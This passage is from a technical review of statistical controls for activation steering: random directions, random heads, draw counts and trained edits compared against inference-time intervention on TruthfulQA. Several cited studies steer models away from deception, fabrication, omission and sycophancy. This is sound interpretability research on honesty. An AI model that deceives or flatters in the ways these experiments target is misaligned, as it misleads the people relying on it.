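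Matching the sum of the lengths can still leave the truthful and random shifts unequal when several heads are in the same layer. If four heads each add a vector of length 1, the combined shift has length 4 when the vectors all point the same way, but only 2 when they are at right angles to each other. Truthful directions may well reinforce each other, while independent random directions usually won't, so it is safer to match the length of the combined vector $b_l$ at each layer.

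Matching each layer separately also matters because the same total strength can have very different effects depending on how it is distributed across layers. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread a fixed total strength over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B in four ways. They measured honesty by checking whether the model's statements under pressure agreed with the beliefs it gave when asked neutrally. The score was 20.8 without steering. With steering, it ranged from 11.9 when they concentrated the strength in a band of layers to 38.0 when the strength followed a smooth curve peaking in the middle.

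Shifts of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. In a pilot for *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering Gemma-4-31B by 16 standard deviations forwards or backwards along the computed direction ruined all 30 stories, while a random shift of the same length ruined none. Luikham also used equal lengths. At a coefficient of −1, the fabrication direction computed from instructed deception raised perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss) from 4.81 to 7.28, while the six random directions raised it to between 5.12 and 5.21. An equal-length control would therefore tend to favour the computed direction if disturbance alone improved the score.

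Luikham's results also allow a rough comparison at equal disturbance. Steering at half strength with the direction for suppressing omission (leaving out relevant facts) gave a perplexity of 5.25, close to that of the random directions at full strength. It lowered the average omission score from 49.7 to 25.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the random directions left it between 44.7 and 59.9. The computed direction's advantage in this experiment therefore does not come from a larger disturbance.

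To match KL divergence directly, Luo and colleagues search for the coefficient that gives each direction a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. They measure it on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under test. This separation matters, because on TruthfulQA itself some of the divergence would come from the improvement in the answers. A small shift of length $c$ changes a score $s$ by about $c\,\langle\nabla s,v\rangle$, where the gradient $\nabla s$ records how fast the score rises in each direction. Fixing the divergence at $D$ also fixes $c$, through the approximation above, so

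$$\Delta s\approx\langle\nabla s,v\rangle\left(\frac{2D}{v^\top F v}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The length has dropped out, so what remains is how efficiently each direction raises the score for a given disturbance.

The drawback is that the random shift may have to be very long, which can take a head far outside its normal range. An equal-length control avoids this. Running both controls makes sense because the two rules fail in different ways. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran both for seven behaviours, including hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The computed directions did substantially better than random directions under either rule.

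### Ways to draw the direction

A uniformly drawn direction can be one along which the head's outputs barely vary. In the example above, on average only 6% of a random vector's squared length would lie along the eight high-variance directions. A truthful direction that lies entirely among those eight might outperform a random one simply because later layers respond to changes along them.

To remove this difference, an experimenter can draw a vector from a normal distribution with the head's own covariance, $g\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$, and scale it to length one. In the example, the standard deviation along such a direction is typically about 1.6, compared with 2 along the truthful direction and 0.63 along the uniform direction. Lee (2024) proposed using the activation covariance to construct a baseline for experiments on how sensitive models are to different directions.

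The experimenter can also randomly shuffle the "true" and "false" labels among the recorded answers, then recompute the mean difference and scale it to length one, keeping the same heads. Shuffling within each question preserves its numbers of true and false answers, so differences between topics can't affect the direction. If a shuffled direction works as well as the real one, the labels did not contribute to the effect.

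At a single head, these two methods give nearly the same distribution. With $n_+$ true and $n_-$ false answers, the mean difference after a full shuffle is approximately normal with covariance $(1/n_++1/n_-)\Sigma$, and scaling to length one removes the scalar factor. The methods differ when the experimenter steers many heads, because covariance directions drawn separately for each head aren't coordinated across heads as the shifts in ITI are. Applying one shuffle to all 48 heads keeps this coordination, since it splits the answers into the same two groups at every head.

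Both methods can produce directions that resemble the truthful one. The typical cosine with $\theta$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}},$$

which is 0.28 in the example, compared with 0.09 for a uniform direction. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce it, because $n_+$ and $n_-$ do not appear.

Luo and colleagues measured how much this overlap matters when steering Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They computed a direction as the mean difference between paired examples at one layer, then compared it with 320 draws of each of three kinds, all at nearly equal KL: uniform directions, directions within the eight dimensions where activations varied most, and mean differences with the sign of each pair flipped at random, which is the equivalent of label shuffling for paired data. The computed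 direction moved the score by 4.23.

| Kind of draw | Effect that 5% of draws exceeded | Draws that beat the computed direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Within the top eight dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The uniform control was by far the easiest to beat. The four sign-flipped draws that beat the computed direction had cosines with it of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were close to it and do little to undermine the claim that direction matters. This overlap limits which alternatives the statistical test can distinguish from the computed direction, but Luo and colleagues point out that it does not by itself make the test invalid. They recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result.

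Shuffled labels do not always have a visible effect. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a study of how models judge answers as correct or incorrect, a shift of one standard deviation along the computed direction moved the model's preference for the "correct" verdict by 2.39 logits (units of log-odds), compared with 0.0018 for shuffled labels and 0.0001 for random directions. However, large individual effects could cancel in these averages, because shuffled directions are as likely to point towards "correct" as away from it. A write-up should therefore give the spread across draws as well as the average.

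### Random directions that change behaviour

Random directions had little effect on LLaMA-7B, but this does not hold for every model and task. In Luikham's experiment, the average omission score was 49.7 without steering, and six random directions at a coefficient of −1.5 gave averages from 40.2 to 63.8. An experimenter who tested only one of them could have concluded that random steering makes the model more forthcoming, or less, depending on which direction was drawn. The effect can also depend on the prompts. When they told the model to deceive by omission, the score was 79.9 without steering, and no random direction at the same strength moved it by more than 1.4 points.

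The experiment also gives clearer evidence that random shifts can make fabricated responses honest, as happened with 35% of them. Luikham always took the model's most probable next token, so a second attempt without steering should have produced the same text. The shifts must therefore have caused the change, apart from any inconsistency in the AI judge that scored the responses.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the random direction reduced social events by 6.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2), and by 7.8 points at double the strength (2.7 to 12.9). These drops are also hard to attribute to chance. The random direction was exactly at right angles to the computed one, so accidental overlap between the two cannot explain the effect. The random shift did not visibly damage the text either. At the higher strength, the annotating model flagged only one story in 100 for disruptive repetition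 and none as degenerate, so a random shift can change the content while leaving the output fluent.

Random shifts sometimes change a model's output in a consistent way. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compared vectors that switch a model between Chinese and English with random vectors of equal length. Some of the larger Qwen models drifted substantially towards English under the random vectors. Averaging over more draws would not remove this drift, because their effects do not cancel out. Comparing the computed direction with the random ones, as well as with the unsteered model, accounts for it.

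Comparison with random vectors sometimes overturns a steering result. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested steering on models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 20 random vectors for each condition. In CheXOne, all three computed vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones. In MedGemma, a vector computed from text about pneumonia scored clearly outside the random range.

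### How many draws

For ITI, one draw is a set of random directions, one for each of the 48 heads. The heads and the 817 questions don't count as separate draws, because they all contribute to a single score.

The simplest test ranks the truthful direction's score among the random ones. If $k$ of $R$ random draws score at least as high,

$$p=\frac{1+k}{R+1}.$$

With $R$ random draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$, however large the effect. This minimum is 0.5 for one draw and about 0.14 for six. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Li and colleagues reported the spread of the random direction's score over five runs. Even if each run used a new direction, the p-value could not have been below about 0.17.

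Testing several hypotheses at once requires more draws. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws of each kind and a threshold of 0.01. Because they compared the computed direction with three kinds of draw, they had to multiply the smallest p-value by three. With 100 draws, the result could not be lower than $3/101\approx0.03$, which is above the threshold. They needed at least 299 draws of each kind and used 320. The same applies to other resampling tests. One secondary analysis in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but the first threshold after correction was about 0.00004, so no result could have been significant.

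The number of draws needed for a stable estimate depends on how much the results vary between draws. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), changing the random vector made little difference, with one standardised effect ranging only from 4.84 to 5.06 across five draws. *GEMS* (2026), which steers models towards chosen groups of words, used three random seeds in each of six conditions. The share of cases in which the probability of the chosen words rose ranged from 10% to 76%, with no consistent pattern across seeds. The average was about 48%, close to chance, but with a single draw the effect could have looked strong in either direction.

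For TruthfulQA, 19 draws require generating and marking 15,523 answers, and 99 draws require 80,883. MC1 takes less compute because the model generates no text, so an experimenter could run 99 draws on MC1 and 19 on True\*Info. With fewer draws, the distance between the scores is still informative. In Luikham's experiment, the computed direction lowered the omission score to 17.4 at a coefficient of −1, while the six random directions gave scores from 44.7 to 59.9. The rank test gives only $p=1/7$, but the computed direction's score is 27 points below the nearest random score, a gap nearly twice the range of all six. If random effects follow roughly a bell curve, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

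## Applying the same shift to random attention heads

*Inference-Time Intervention* does not include a random-head control, but it does compare shifting the 48 chosen heads on LLaMA-7B with two alternatives. The first shifts all 1,024 heads. The second joins the outputs of every head into one vector, trains a single probe on it, and shifts the 6,144 numbers with the largest probe weights, which is as many numbers as 48 heads contain. Li and colleagues searched for the best strength separately in each case.

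| Where the shift goes | Best $\alpha$ | True\*Info (%) | True (%) | MC1 (%) | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 28.3 | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Individual numbers | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 28.7 | 4.01 | 1.95 |
| 48 chosen heads | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

Shifting individual numbers produced the most true answers, but the informativeness rate fell to about 71%. Cross-entropy rose from 2.16 without steering to 4.01, so the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Shifting all heads did little damage but raised True\*Info by only 4.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the chosen heads. On MC1, all three methods scored within half a point of each other.

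These results suggest that shifting a few dozen heads works better than shifting the whole model. They don't show whether it matters which heads are chosen, because a random set of 48 would concentrate the shift just as much.

The all-heads result gives a rough idea of how strong a random-head shift would have to be. KL divergence grows with approximately the square of the strength, so shifting all heads at $\alpha=20$ instead of 5 would give a KL of about $16\times0.08\approx1.3$. A random set of 48 contains 4.7% of the heads. It would produce about 4.7% of that KL, or 0.06, if shifts at different heads have unrelated effects on the output, and about $0.047^2$ of it, or 0.003, if they all push the output the same way. Both figures are far below the 0.27 of the chosen heads. Reusing $\alpha=20$ would probably mean comparing a large disturbance with a small one, so the random heads need their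 own search over strengths, preferably one that continues until their KL matches that of the chosen heads.

### Sixteen chosen heads against sixteen random sets

Wang and Veitch ran the missing control on Alpaca-7B. They drew 16 random sets of 16 heads and computed a new mass mean shift and standard deviation for each head. For each set, they steered the model at a range of strengths and scored the answers with GPT-judge. They compared the results with those for the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

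Shifting the chosen heads gave a significantly higher True\*Info score than shifting random heads ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The chosen heads also gave better trade-offs between truthfulness and informativeness and between MC1 and KL divergence. The second trade-off is some evidence against explaining the result by a difference in how much the shifts disturb the model.

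The p-value looks more precise than the design allows. A rank test with 16 random sets can't give a p-value below $1/17\approx0.06$, so the published one must come from a test that assumes a shape for the distribution of scores or counts several scores from each set. The chosen heads score much higher than the random sets, but the exact p-value isn't very informative.

Wang and Veitch describe ITI as an intervention on 16 heads, whereas Li and colleagues chose 48 after trying a range of values. A larger random set is more likely to include some useful heads. On average, a random set of 16 shares 0.25 heads with the chosen 16, while a random set of 48 shares 2.25 with the chosen 48. Random heads might therefore do somewhat better at ITI's published setting of 48 heads than they did in this test.

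### A poor probe comes with a poor vector

The random heads may have performed worse because of their vectors. Wang and Veitch warn that a head with a poor probe may also get a mostly noisy direction.

A simplified case shows how bad the vectors could be. Suppose a head's 128 outputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for true and false answers are a distance $g$ apart. With equal numbers of true and false answers to classify, the best possible probe has accuracy $\Phi(g/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The cosine between the computed direction and the real one is about

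$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+128\left(\frac1{n_+}+\frac1{n_-}\right)}},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of true and false answers behind the averages. Wang and Veitch trained on 60% of TruthfulQA's questions, which would supply about 1,570 true and 2,010 false answers.

| Probe accuracy | Distance $g$ | Cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 56% | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 69% | 1.0 | 0.93 |
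| 83% | 1.9 | 0.98 |

In this case, a head with 69% probe accuracy gets nearly as good a vector as the best heads. The vector is mostly noise only when the probe's accuracy is close to chance. Li and colleagues found many such heads in every layer, so a random set would usually include some. The real vectors are probably noisier than the table suggests, because answers to the same question are similar and so provide less independent information.

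ITI shifts a head by $\alpha$ standard deviations even when the head has no information about truth, because it measures the standard deviation $\sigma$ along whatever direction it has computed. At such heads that direction is nearly arbitrary, so the random-head control is almost the same as shifting random heads along random directions.

Wang and Veitch's result therefore supports ITI as a complete method, since ranking the heads by probe accuracy clearly helps when the vectors come from averages. It is much weaker evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness. The chosen heads' lead in True\*Info largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained edits at the same random sets of heads.

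An experimenter using untrained shifts can still check how much vector quality matters. They can plot each random set's score against the average accuracy of its probes, or draw random sets only from heads outside the top $K$ whose probes are well above chance. If random sets with reasonably accurate probes do nearly as well as the chosen heads, the earlier failures probably came from the vectors.

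### Which heads to draw from

The simplest random-head control draws heads uniformly from the whole model. On LLaMA-7B, the most accurate probes were mainly in the early and middle layers, so a uniform draw also moves part of the shift to later layers. Drawing the same number of heads from each layer as in the chosen set removes this difference. Matching the heads on other properties can address other differences, but each added condition leaves fewer heads to draw from.

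| How to draw the heads | Question it answers | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from all heads | Would any $K$ heads do? | Depth, size of the shift, quality of the vector |
| Same number from each layer | Would any heads at these depths do? | Size of the shift, quality of the vector |
| Same layer and similar output size | Would equally forceful heads do? | Quality of the vector |
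| Similar probe accuracy, outside the chosen set | Would equally readable heads do? | Depth and output size, unless matched too |

Running both the uniform and layer-matched controls shows whether the depth of the heads matters. In a 14-billion-parameter model from *The Point of No Return*, intervening at the selected heads made deceptive commitments 53.2% less likely, compared with 13.6% for uniformly drawn heads and 9.1% for layer-matched heads. In the study's 7-billion-parameter model, the layer-matched heads had a slightly larger effect than the uniformly drawn ones, so neither version is consistently the stronger control.

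*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of interventions inside models, uses a stricter match. It pairs each of eight selected heads with a control from the same layer and the same key-value group, a set of heads that share part of their attention computation. The controls also resemble the selected heads in how narrowly they attend and how large their outputs are. The controls were not matched on their effect on the model's answers, which would have removed the difference being tested. On 256 new prompts, disabling the selected heads still weakened the model's preference for the right answer much more than disabling the controls did.

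The experimenter also has to decide whether a random set may include chosen heads. If 48 of 1,024 heads are chosen, about nine in ten random sets of 48 will contain at least one of them. This overlap can matter a lot if a few heads produce most of the effect. Layer matching increases the overlap. If the chosen set takes eight of a layer's 32 heads, eight random heads from that layer will include two of the chosen ones on average. Excluding the chosen heads tests more cleanly whether other heads can produce the same effect.

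These decisions can change a study's conclusion. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. They ranked the heads in 12 ways and kept the top 100 from each ranking. They then forced those heads to attend to one photo in a grid of four, and measured how much more probable the correct answer was when they chose the correct photo rather than a wrong one.

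No chosen set was clearly better than 20 random sets drawn from the same layers, and the smallest rank p-value was 0.14. Kadir and Sonntag then drew 20 random sets that also matched how strongly each head attended to images. Four of the 12 chosen sets beat all of these. Drawing random heads from any layer, rather than the same layers, could reverse a comparison. One chosen set scored 0.102, slightly above the 0.084 average of its layer-matched random sets but far below the 0.331 average of random sets from any layer.

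The four wins are not strong evidence that those sets are special, because 20 draws are too few for a significant result after correcting for 12 comparisons. An experimenter who tried only one way of drawing heads could have reported either conclusion. A single random set would have been even less reliable, because individual layer-matched sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, while the chosen sets ranged from −0.30 to 0.17.

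The strength of the intervention also mattered. In a small pilot with much weaker steering, three of four chosen sets beat all five of their random sets, but at full strength they fell within the random range. Kadir and Sonntag changed where heads attend, whereas ITI adds a vector to their outputs, so we can infer little about ITI from the size of these effects. Studies should still report random-head results at several strengths, because very strong steering may hide a real difference between heads.

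### Truth can be read from many heads

ITI's case for choosing heads starts from the finding that some probes do much better than others. A later paper, *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024), replaces the linear probes with small neural networks on LLaMA-2-7B. It concludes that knowledge of truth is "much more diffused" across the heads than linear probes suggest, with the largest change in the first six layers.

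A head may be a poor place for ITI's shift even if a neural network can tell true answers from false ones using the head's outputs. Suppose the outputs for false answers cluster around zero, while those for true answers fall into two groups, one on each side. A neural network can separate the two kinds of answer, but their averages are the same, so the mass mean shift gives no useful direction.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues did get better results with the new ranking, which alone raised MC1 from ITI's 36.4% to 40.8%. But KL divergence also rose from 0.40 to 1.40, so the gain may come partly from a larger disturbance and partly from better heads.

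Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in newer models in *HalluTracer*. Their detector takes a reading from one head in every layer and averages the readings to predict whether a statement is true. Picking each layer's head at random, instead of taking the one with the best probe, changed the detector's AUROC by at most 0.7 points across nine combinations of model and dataset. AUROC is the probability, here in percent, that the detector ranks a random true example and a random false one in the right order. Averaging over all layers also beat the best single layer in all 18 combinations tested, by 0.55 to 5.15 points.

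A set of heads can therefore carry plenty of information about truth even if nobody selected it for that purpose. The average uses dozens of heads and their errors partly cancel, so any one random head may still be a poor truth detector.

Li and colleagues' probe on all 1,024 heads together was 84.4% accurate, only 1.1 points better than the probe on the best single head. Most heads may repeat the same information, or the joint probe may have failed to learn what the other heads could add, because it had 131,072 weights and fewer than 5,000 training answers.

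If probes can read truth from many heads, high probe accuracy at the chosen heads is weak evidence that they have a special role. They may only be the heads where this shared information is easiest to extract.

### Reading a property and controlling it

A head can carry a clear signal that later layers barely use. For a small shift, the change in a score $s$ is about

$$\Delta s\approx\alpha\sum_{l,h}\sigma_l^h\,\big\langle\nabla_l s,\;W_l^h\theta_l^h\big\rangle,$$

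where the sum runs over the steered heads and $\nabla_l s$ records how fast the score rises as the residual stream after layer $l$ moves in each direction. Probe accuracy depends on how far apart the true and false outputs are compared with their spread. It does not depend on the output matrix $W_l^h$ or on $\nabla_l s$, which determine what the shift does to the answer. Ranking heads by probe accuracy therefore leaves out half of what matters for steering.

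Two experiments on reasoning test this distinction. They steer models towards correct solutions to mathematical problems, which is related to avoiding common misconceptions but not the same.

Dutta and colleagues rank heads using a formula close to the one above. They compare the first words of the model's correct and incorrect responses and convert the difference into a direction $u$ in the residual stream. Each head's score is $\langle u,W_l^h\sigma_l^h\theta_l^h\rangle$, an estimate of how strongly shifting the head would favour the first words of correct responses. They choose eight heads from a narrow band of late layers, where these scores are highest.

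In the comparison on 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) described earlier, steering these heads in Llama-3.1-8B improved accuracy by about four points, while steering random heads from the same layers gave almost no improvement. Dutta and colleagues also steered the eight heads whose probes predicted correctness most accurately, using directions computed in the same way. Accuracy fell from 40.8% to 23.6%, well below the result for random heads. Part of that drop may come from the settings, because they tried no strength below $\alpha=8$ and the heads with the best probes could be in any layer.

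Most of the gain came from a few heads. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, steering eight heads raised accuracy by 18.7 points, and steering the best one alone raised it by 10.0. Reversing the direction at the chosen heads lowered accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 65.0% without steering, which is strong evidence that the sign of the shift matters.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that both the heads and the direction are necessary. The evidence for the heads has some gaps:

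- The random heads probably received a smaller push. The ranking favours heads where $W_l^h\sigma_l^h\theta_l^h$ is long, and the test used the same $\alpha$ for both sets. Dutta and colleagues matched the total length of the shifts when they compared layers, but not when they compared heads.
- The difference between chosen and random heads was 3.9 points, or about 20 problems out of 500. The unsteered score itself was 40.8% in this test and 42.4% in their main results. On GSM8K, where the gain was much larger, they report no random-head comparison.
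- The chosen heads may control how the model starts its answer. Correct responses tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and steering made the model write out more of its working. Average length on GSM8K rose from 93 tokens to 143. A head can be a good switch for this habit without holding any judgement about whether an answer is correct.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for chosen heads. They trained a small 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle where it combines six numbers to reach a target. The model can go back when it gets stuck, and it solved about 71% of the puzzles. By the end of its working, probes could predict with an AUROC of about 94% whether its final answer would be correct.

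They chose heads by the distance between the averages for correct and incorrect solutions, then compared them with random heads at several set sizes. They tuned the strength separately for each set and tested each setting on 512 problems. The chosen heads did not consistently outperform the random ones, either on the final answer or on whether the model's next step kept the target within reach.

Steering hardly worked at any set of heads, however. In a related test on 256 problems, the mean-difference direction at best corrected five answers and made four correct ones wrong. Using the probe direction at all 22 heads corrected three and made seven wrong. These differences could easily come from chance. Even vectors trained to raise the probability of a correct final answer brought no consistent improvement, so noisy averages are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

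We can't learn much from a random-head control when steering the chosen heads has no effect. Overlap between the sets is also hard to avoid in such a small model, since two random sets of 11 heads out of 22 would share more than five on average. The experiment therefore gives less support to the claim that all heads are equally useful than to the claim that a model can contain a readable signal that doesn't help to steer it.

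The two studies are compatible. Nwadike and colleagues selected heads by how well their outputs separated correct from incorrect solutions, which resembles ITI's method, and gained nothing. Dutta and colleagues selected heads by their expected effect on the output and gained a few points over random heads. The selection method may not be the reason, because the models differ so much in size and training. A simple, direct test on truthfulness would be to choose one set of heads by probe accuracy and another by predicted effect on the answer, then compare both with random sets at equal KL.

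A model can rely on a set of heads even when steering them works no better than steering random ones. Besides steering their image heads, Kadir and Sonntag blocked those heads from attending to the image. For two of the 12 chosen sets, this reduced the probability of the right answer far more than blocking any of 250 random sets did, yet the same two sets steered no better than random ones. ITI and its random-head control only test whether a set of heads is effective for steering. To find out whether a model relies on the chosen heads when it answers truthfully, an experimenter would have to disable them and compare the damage with that from disabling random heads.

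## Training the best edit at random heads

A fair comparison of two locations uses the best edit available at each. Wang and Veitch repeated their first test with vectors found by gradient descent, because poor vectors may have limited the random heads' performance the first time.

The approximation for small shifts shows what training can gain. A shift of length $c$ along a unit vector $v$ at one head changes a score $s$ by about

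$$c\,\big\langle \nabla_l s,\;W_l^h v\big\rangle=c\,\big\langle (W_l^h)^\top\nabla_l s,\;v\big\rangle\;\le\;c\,\big\lVert (W_l^h)^\top\nabla_l s\big\rVert .$$

The right-hand side is the largest effect that a shift of this length can have at that head, reached only when $v$ points along $(W_l^h)^\top\nabla_l s$. ITI's mean difference may point in a different direction. Training optimizes the direction, so it comes closer to measuring the effect of the head alone.

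Training can also miss the best edit, so although success at a head shows that a good edit exists there, failure doesn't rule one out. Wang and Veitch found that smaller sets of heads needed higher learning rates: 0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for 16 heads and 0.002 for a single head. Using the same rate throughout would probably have made the small sets look less effective than they are.

### From answer pairs to a vector at each head

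Each training example pairs a true and a false answer to the same question, taken from the reference answers that ITI uses. TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question. The 6,560 pairs come from 60% of the questions.

Training raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, using a loss called IPO (identity preference optimisation). For pair $i$, with question $x_i$, true answer $y_i^+$ and false answer $y_i^-$, let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probabilities and $\pi_\phi$ the edited model's. The edit has moved the pair by

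$$m_i=\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+|x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-|x_i)},$$

and training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(m_i-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 .$$

The setting $\tau$ fixes how far the edit should go. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so the odds of the true answer against the false one should rise by a factor of $e^5\approx148$. At $\tau=0.5$ the target is 1, a factor of about 2.7. Wang and Veitch tried five values across this range. The square penalises overshooting as well as falling short, which discourages the edited model from drifting further than it needs to. (They print the formula as something to maximise. This must be a slip, because maximising it would push the pairs away from the target.)

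The edit changes the output matrix $W_l$ of each attention layer, which multiplies the joined outputs $a_l$ of all the heads in that layer. Wang and Veitch add a rank-1 matrix, the product of a column vector $p_l$ and a row vector $r_l^\top$. This is the smallest version of LoRA, a common method of cheap fine-tuning. The layer then computes

$$(W_l+p_l r_l^\top)\,a_l=W_l a_l+\langle r_l,a_l\rangle\,p_l ,$$

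so the weight change amounts to adding a fixed vector $p_l$ with a strength that varies from token to token.

The vector $p_l$ enters the residual stream after the layer has combined its heads, so it does not yet belong to any of them. To divide it among the heads, Wang and Veitch write $p_l=W_l v_l$. This costs nothing as long as $W_l$, a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, is invertible. The added term becomes

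$$\langle r_l,a_l\rangle\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_l^h v_l^h .$$

Each $v_l^h$ is a vector of 128 numbers added at one head, like $\sigma\theta$ in ITI, and $\langle r_l,a_l\rangle$ replaces the strength $\alpha$. They confine the edit to a chosen set of heads by fixing $v_l^h$ at zero for all the others.

That restriction limits which heads the edit changes, but the method as they describe it doesn't similarly restrict $r_l$, which covers all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore take its strength from a more informative head in the same layer. A single-head edit also has far more freedom than an ITI shift, with 128 trained numbers in $v_l^h$ and another 4,096 in $r_l$. Wang and Veitch say that a constant strength would work too, but that they let it vary to get closer to the best possible edit. A constant strength would be a stricter test of whether the head itself matters.

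### Sixteen heads, then one

Training edits at all 1,024 heads brought Alpaca-7B close to a perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI did. Wang and Veitch treat this as the best achievable result. They describe it as aligning the full model, although the edits change only the attention output matrices, each by a rank-1 term. ITI had worked less well when it shifted every head than when it shifted a chosen few. That disadvantage disappears with training, so it probably came from ITI's averaged vectors.

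Trained edits at the 16 heads with the best probes, 1.6% of the total, did about as well as trained edits at all heads. But Wang and Veitch also trained edits at the same random sets of heads where untrained shifts had often had no noticeable effect, and these often did just as well as edits at the chosen heads. The success of the chosen heads is therefore not strong evidence for localization. The chosen heads could still have a modest average advantage, because Wang and Veitch show this comparison only in plots, without the kind of significance test they gave for the untrained shifts.

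A difference would also be hard to see so close to the top of the scale, where both sets of heads would look equal even if one could do more. Wang and Veitch left more room for a difference to appear by editing only one head.

They drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each. Five of the 24 (21%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 42%) matched the result for all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 70 to 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would each match that result alone.

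This largely explains the result for 16 heads. If 21% of heads suffice alone, the chance that a random set of 16 contains at least one of them is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{19}{24}\right)^{16}\approx 98\%,$$

and even at 7% it would be about 69%. Training can leave the other heads in the set almost unused. The two experiments are therefore less independent than they look, and the one with single heads carries most of the weight.

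Location may still matter, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full result, either because they are worse places to steer from or because training failed there. None of the five successful heads had a top probe, but this is not surprising. Only 16 of the 1,024 heads belong to the chosen set, so five heads picked at random would all miss it about 92% of the time. The experiment shows that a head can succeed without a good probe, but not whether heads with good probes succeed more often than others.

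On multiple-choice questions, the chosen heads still did slightly better than random ones after training, but by a smaller margin than with ITI. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for changing what the model "knows", meaning the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers, but not for controlling what it writes. They add that the evidence for this is not rigorous.

### Random heads in LOFIT

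In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) used a similar design and reached a much more favourable conclusion about localization. Wang and Veitch first presented their result at a workshop that year, and neither paper cites the other.

LOFIT trains in two stages. In the first, it multiplies the output of every head by learned factors, with a penalty that keeps most factors close to one, and selects the heads whose factors changed most. In the second, it drops the factors and trains a fixed offset vector at each selected head. To test whether the selection mattered, Yin and colleagues also trained offsets at randomly drawn heads and at the heads ITI would choose. The table gives MC1 accuracy on TruthfulQA in percent. The last column is the gain over the unsteered model from random heads, divided by the same gain from ITI's heads.

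| Model | Heads edited | Unsteered | Random heads | ITI-chosen heads | LOFIT-chosen heads | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 16 | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B | 32 | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 63% |
| Llama 2-13B | 48 | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 92% |

For Llama 2-7B, for example, the share is

$$\frac{46.6-28.4}{57.1-28.4}=\frac{18.2}{28.7}\approx 63\%.$$

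The heads Yin and colleagues selected beat random ones in every row, a result they stress, but random heads recover more than nine tenths of the gain on two of the three models. Each score is based on about 815 questions and has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the gaps of 1.5 and 2.2 points between random and ITI-chosen heads could easily be noise. The 10.5-point gap on Llama 2-7B is too large to be this kind of noise, but it could still come from an unlucky draw of heads, since the comparison gives one score per model with no spread across draws.

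Training the offsets made more difference than choosing the heads. ITI's untrained shift, applied to the same number of heads, scored 29.7 on Gemma-7B, 33.4 on Llama 2-7B and 32.7 on Llama 2-13B. Trained offsets at ITI-chosen heads scored 23.7 to 27.0 points higher. Even at random heads, trained offsets beat the untrained shift at chosen heads by at least 13.2 points on every model.

The two other tasks in the comparison gave similar results. On MQuAKE, where the model has to reason from an altered fact given in the question, random heads recovered between 85% and 97% of the gain from ITI-chosen heads. On CLUTRR, a test of family relationships, random heads beat ITI-chosen heads by 1 to 3 points on all three models.

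Some informed ways of choosing heads did much worse than choosing them at random. On Llama 2-13B, random heads reached an MC1 of 54.3. Training offsets in the layer with the most accurate probe gave 31.5, barely above the unsteered model. Yin and colleagues also tried training offsets at every head, keeping the heads with the largest offsets and training those again, which gave 40.1. So location does matter for trained offsets, at least in that some sets of heads are bad. Choosing heads at random across the whole model seems to avoid the worst sets.

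#### Heads chosen for another task

Yin and colleagues also selected heads for one task and trained the offsets for another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads selected for the task itself consistently did better. Using another task's heads lowered MC1 on TruthfulQA by up to 10 points, and on Llama 2-13B the score could fall below that of random heads. On CLUTRR, heads selected for the task had no such advantage.

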